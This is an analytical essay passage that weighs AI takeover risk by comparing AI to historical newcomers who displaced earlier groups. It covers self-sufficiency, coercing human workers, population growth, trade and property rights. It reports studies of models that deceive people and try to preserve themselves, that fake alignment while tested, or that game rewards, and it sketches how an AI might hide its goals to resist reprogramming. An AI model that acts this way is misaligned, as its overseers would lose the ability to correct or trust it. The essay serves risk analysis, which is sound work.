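*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, made the classic case for the outside view. Kahneman had once joined a team that was writing a curriculum on decision-making for schools in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After they made their forecasts, someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He replied that about 40 per cent had given up, and that none of the others he could think of had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own forecast, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

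Kahneman and Lovallo argued that people who plan from the details imagine one plausible route to success and overlook the many ways a long project can go wrong, most of which nobody could list in advance. A record of similar projects includes the effects of those surprises. It also helps correct the opposite mistake of thinking a disaster is likely because someone can describe it vividly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, accepted forecasting from past cases for homework but not for AI. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he discusses Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline, which correctly predicted the new result. He compares forecasting the next essay to drawing another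 ball from a barrel after seeing many similar balls come out. With self-improving AI, he argues, there are no earlier draws to go by.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called arguments over which past cases to use "reference class tennis". One blogger had compared belief in a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, to earlier beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to compare the singularity itself to major jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. These comparisons suggest, respectively, that nothing will happen, that the whole economy will speed up, and that everything will change beyond recognition.

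Hanson's reference class has the advantage of being quantified. In the figures Yudkowsky cites, the doubling time fell from 34 million years for animal brains to 230,000 years for human hunters, 860 years for farmers and about 15 years for the industrial economy. Hanson extrapolated to a doubling time of one or two weeks after the next jump. But dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives about 3 to 14 weeks, so the forecast is sensitive to the extrapolation method even within the same reference class.

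Yudkowsky mainly complained that people used the outside view to end discussion by treating any further argument about how AI works as a sign of overconfidence. Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair to him, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views relying on visible features of known value and inside views relying on longer chains of reasoning about hidden features. He suggested comparing how reliable each kind of reasoning had been in the past.

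Yudkowsky was right that success with essays and curricula doesn't show the method works for a class of three or four very different events, and that people can search for a class that supports what they already believe. But they can choose a causal story in the same way, and that is harder to catch. Yudkowsky proposed to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. It is honest to be vague when the evidence is thin, but vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its collaboration argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another thought the concerned side had little choice but to make such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen.

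### Several classes, then causes

Forecasters can avoid much of this dispute by starting with several reference classes, then adjusting for specific, checkable differences between past and present that are known to affect the outcome. In Alexander's example, centuries of records suggest a 25 per cent chance of a major natural plague in any given century, or about 20 per cent between 2023 and 2100. Medicine is now better than it was in most of those centuries, so the estimate should come down.

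A forecast about AI needs more than one starting figure. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control is 80 per cent in the class of new species, 5 per cent for new technologies and 30 per cent for new institutions. Weighting these classes at 30, 40 and 30 per cent gives an average of 35 per cent. Weights of 60, 20 and 20 give 55 per cent, and weights of 10, 70 and 20 give about 18 per cent. Quoting only the 35 per cent hides most of the uncertainty. One of the concerned forecasters said that when different classes give different answers, people should at least doubt "extremely confident starting points".

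The next step is to ask what caused the outcomes in each class and whether the same causes apply to AI. A safeguard that had no equivalent in the past cases and halved the odds of losing control would lower the probability from 35 per cent to 21 per cent. If AI had an advantage that past newcomers lacked, and it doubled the odds, the probability would instead rise to 52 per cent.

These adjustments can bring back the bias that the outside view was meant to remove, since it is easy to think of reasons why this time is different. Choosing the classes before looking up their rates helps prevent this, as does stating each adjustment separately so that others can challenge it. It also helps to count each cause only once. For example, someone who gives the species class extra weight because AI might have goals of its own shouldn't raise the final figure again for the same reason.

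## How far advanced AI resembles the groups that displaced others

Most newcomers who displaced an earlier group wanted something that group had. They also tended to outnumber it eventually, could manage without it, and had goals it did not influence. AI in late 2026 meets some of these conditions partly and others hardly at all, but that could change for several of them within decades, or possibly years.

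### Wanting the same things

Early farmers took over the fertile soils where foragers lived but spread little into the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, which were poorly suited to their farming. AI systems do not need food, but they need chips, and their data centres use electricity, water and land, which people also need. For now, companies buy these things to sell AI services, so if a data centre raises electricity prices in a nearby town, the residents are competing with other people, not with the AI.

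Richards and colleagues listed three ways in which one species has driven another extinct: by competing for resources, by hunting it and by changing its environment. They argued in 2023 that none applied to AI, because humans supply its resources, it can't physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on human decisions. They made an exception for AI that controls weapons of mass destruction, which they thought would be dangerous even without superintelligence.

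Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much more conflict over resources. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). On the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* argues that a superintelligence could find more efficient uses for the matter and energy in human bodies. This would take technology far beyond today's. Even without it, an AI that kept building power stations and data centres for its own purposes could take land from people, much as farmers and loggers took it from gorillas.

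### Living without people

Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people as much as people depend on plants for oxygen, because people mine the metals, build the power stations, make the chips and lay the cables. A superintelligence would presumably know this and try to preserve humanity, so they consider mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, far more likely than competition.

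AI's dependence on people does not ensure mutualism. People depend on plants but have cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age, because they need plants in general and not any particular forest. The history of slavery shows that people can be dominated even when their labor is needed. An AI that needed workers would have a reason to keep enough people alive, but that need would give it no reason to let them make decisions.

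Richards and colleagues accept that full automation would end AI's dependence on humans. If machines did all the mining, shipping, building and chipmaking, a superintelligent AI might decide humans were unnecessary. They think such an economy is unlikely in the foreseeable future, and that each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans died. She writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that this would require AIs to direct robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build new power sources. Eventually the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

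An AI that wanted to survive would need to be self-sufficient before it killed the last humans, or have enough supplies to last until it was. Taking control might require much less. Cotra points out that AIs could manipulate or coerce people into doing the physical work. Similarly, Pizarro ruled Peru through puppet emperors long before there were enough Spaniards to run the country.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

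Cotra and Lee both think that AI needs a lot of people today. Cotra guesses tens of millions, but would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them. Lee thinks AI might still need tens of millions even if it made all the decisions and told workers what to do through earpieces. If a robot could do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would still have to be there for the remaining 1 per cent, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

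Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the AI controlling them is bad, and AI companies are rapidly improving it. Lee is more worried about the robots' bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when they are cut, whereas a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would be too expensive to use. He adds that Starship's delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

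Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 in the first year and doubled output every year, the total would reach a million after about seven years, ten million after ten and 100 million after a little over thirteen, ignoring any that wore out. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, so this growth rate would fit her forecast. Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion, which would take more than ten years at this rate even if the robots were already good enough.

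Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors, expects production to grow much faster. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, says he thinks superintelligent AI could convert car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime, and create a robot economy within months. Car makers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so the factory space exists, but the factories would be of little use without people or machines that know how to run them.

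Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in those workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies could profit from training AI on these tasks, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The profit motive is a good reason to expect companies to automate chip factories, but a weaker reason to expect them to automate the thousands of minor suppliers those factories depend on.

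Long before AI can do without people, it might need so few that its dependence on them offers humanity little protection. Tens of millions of workers could refuse to cooperate, and no one could easily force them all. But Cotra warns that an AI that needed only a few thousand could rely on people it had coerced or who willingly took its side.

### Numbers and speed

Many past newcomers succeeded partly through population growth, which is slow in humans. Even at 2 per cent a year, a human population takes about 35 years to double. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that copying an AI is as easy as copying and pasting, and warn that AIs with an unrestricted right to reproduce could soon outnumber people many times over.

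The number of AI copies that can run at once depends on the supply of chips and electricity. If that supply doubled every year, the AI population could double too, and more efficient software could make it grow even faster. Annual doubling would multiply the population about 33 million times over 25 years, roughly one human generation. Shortages would presumably end such growth much sooner, but even if it lasted only a few years, the AI population would have grown faster in that time than any human population has.

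AI systems, however numerous, would resemble a migrating people only if they pursued the same goal together. A million copies of a chatbot answering separate customers' questions have no common goal. Copies of a single system might cooperate more easily than the conquistadors, who soon fought and killed each other over control of Peru. But copies with different instructions might work against one another or report one another to their owners.

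Speed also affects how well the earlier group can respond, as the contrast between Japan and the Moriori shows. Rodriguez, summarizing the interview with Kokotajlo, describes a steady exponential trend under which AI would complete month-long tasks within a couple more years. Kokotajlo thinks AI could then automate AI research, which would speed up all further progress.

Cotra writes that AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research and development as they can. Outsiders learn of their progress mainly from the companies' own reports. These reports deserve caution because the companies choose what to measure and investors reward signs of rapid progress. It can also be hard to say what counts as automation when a person chooses the question and a machine does most of the work.

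If Lee is right about robots, AI could become very capable at desk work long before it could run a mine. During that period it would resemble the early conquistadors more than the farmers who settled Europe, since it might gain power quickly while still relying on the existing population's labour. Cotra expects a stage when nobody can tell whether AI still needs people, because robots do most of the work and it is unclear how easily they could replace the few remaining human workers. This is a problem for Richards and colleagues, whose checkpoints are useful only if people notice when they reach one and are willing to stop. Companies that profit from each further step might not be willing to stop.

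### Choosing the newcomer's goals

Neanderthals could not influence what modern humans wanted, whereas AI developers choose the text a model learns from, the behaviour they reward, the tools it can use and whether to release it. Salib and Goldstein note that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which the company itself judged too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Few groups in the past could hold back a more capable newcomer just by deciding to.

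The closest precedent is the breeding of domestic animals. For thousands of years, herders kept the tamer cattle and ended up with animals they could manage. Competition between AI products could have a similar effect. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent. It is worth much less than one with 80 per cent overlap, so the owner will want to reprogram or replace it. But unlike cattle, an AI could know what it was being selected for, and it would then have a reason to hide its goals or resist the change.

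Some AI systems have already behaved like this in experiments. Salib and Goldstein cite Alexander Meinke and colleagues, who found that leading models would deceive people and try to preserve themselves when this served the goal they were pursuing. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who showed that a model can conceal its preferences and appear to share its developers' goals only while they are testing it. Both papers appeared around the end of 2024 and used situations the researchers had constructed, so they don't measure how often newer systems behave this way in ordinary use. But they do show that developers can choose how to train a system without choosing its goals.

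Developers can also get the wrong result without deception, if an AI finds a way to earn its reward without doing what they wanted. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues maintain a long list of examples. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said of the systems then in use that "we are not very good at controlling them".

Human influence over AI's design may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their published safety plans that they will rely increasingly on AI. Checking everything the AI does would slow the work down, but checking less may give it an opportunity to take over. If an AI trained its successors with little human oversight, people would have little more influence over those successors than Neanderthals had over modern humans.

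According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Past displacements are evidence only about the second question.

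### No shared descendants

Neanderthals and many of Europe's foragers disappeared as separate populations but left descendants among the newcomers. If Neanderthals had been unable to have children with modern humans, the same events would have ended in their extinction. Humans and AI can't have children together, so the many historical cases of absorption are less reassuring about AI than they look.

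People who hope humans will merge with AI usually imagine doing it through brain implants or by copying human minds into computers. Nobody knows how to copy a mind, and current implants, which let some paralysed people move a cursor by thought, are far from making anyone part of an AI.

AI inherits something from people because it learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Salib and Goldstein speculate that this could lead AIs to prefer that humans do certain tasks. It might also lead an AI to share other human values, or only to describe them convincingly. And a culture can survive after the people who created it lose power, as Latin did after the fall of the Roman Empire.

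### Trading instead of fighting

Even very unequal groups often trade. For example, Europeans bought furs from Indigenous peoples in North America for centuries. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us sometimes reply that we don't trade with ants.

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that people don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, not because ants are weak. If we could, ants could clean pipes, chase away other insects or leave our kitchens on request. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. For perhaps $5 a day they might clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. But Grace accepts that people might eventually be less useful to AI than ants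 could be to us.

She is probably right about the ants, but a common language has not reliably protected weaker groups of people. The Māori who conquered the Moriori spoke a closely related language but could get more by force.

Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask when force stops being the better option. In their model, humans and AI each decide whether to attack the other, and the numbers represent how much each side gains:

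| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other leaves it alone (5,000 rather than 3,000) or attacks (1,000 rather than nothing). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. A promise of peace doesn't help, because no court could punish a side that broke it and won.

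To keep people safe, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, as companies can. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each exchange gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, so a patient AI would do better to keep trading.

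The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing a gain less the later it comes. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, the total value of trading forever is 3 / (1 − *δ*), which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. With one exchange a week, trade therefore beats attack only if the AI discounts the future by less than about 3 per cent a year. That discount has to include the risk that humans attack first or that the AI stops needing them. The 3 per cent threshold depends on invented payoffs, and larger or more frequent exchanges would raise it.

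Even when trade has a higher payoff, a side that expects to be attacked should attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Peace therefore also requires each side to trust the other not to attack. The payoffs are the same for both sides, which suits evenly matched opponents, but an AI that could win easily would lose less by fighting, as the Māori with muskets did.

There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases people on each side could do useful work, and it is not obvious that this would remain true of humans and AI.

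#### What people could sell

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that human work could stay valuable even if AI were better at everything. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of chips. Controlling maintenance robots would take computing time away from finding primes, so the AI might pay people to maintain its servers. People don't need AI chips to live, and the AI could pay them in things it can produce easily, such as medical discoveries.

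The argument fails if electricity is the scarce resource instead, because people need energy to live and work, and the AI could do the same maintenance with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The AI could also trade with people for their land and other resources, but only until it had bought everything it wanted.

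As with horses, the work left for humans may also be worth less than it costs them to live. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* argues that sufficiently cheap and capable AI would drive the price of labour towards zero. In the prime-number example, abundant cheap chips would have this effect because the AI would gain little by freeing chips from maintenance work.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have anything to sell for long. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, argues that almost any problem has a more efficient solution than humans. They think humans would survive only if AI still found them useful or cared about them, and they expect neither if companies race to build superintelligence. They point out that people keep the remaining horses mostly because they like them. The example also shows that even slight affection can be enough for survival, since keeping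 some horses costs people very little. Whether an AI would have even that much concern for people depends on its training, which can't be predicted from history.

#### Who enforces the bargain

The theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side is free to refuse a trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* uses David Ricardo's example, in which England and Portugal both gain by exchanging cloth for wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on his goals. They could no longer refuse to trade and support themselves, as they could in Ricardo's example, because refusing would mean death.

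Property rights are supposed to prevent this, and Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade give the stronger side a reason to respect them. For example, governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies leave, because that would end a profitable relationship. But Salib and Goldstein also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, even though this damaged Portugal's trade.

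Rights have also failed to protect the weaker side when it turned out to own something valuable. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there a few years later, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Supreme Court upheld compensation in 1980, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

Macau is a more hopeful example, because the Portuguese paid rent there for nearly 300 years. But China could have expelled them for most of that time, and they stopped paying in the 1840s, soon after Britain defeated China in war. Humans are in a position similar to China's before that defeat while they control the chips and electricity AI needs. They have more bargaining power to secure lasting terms now than they would after AI could supply itself.
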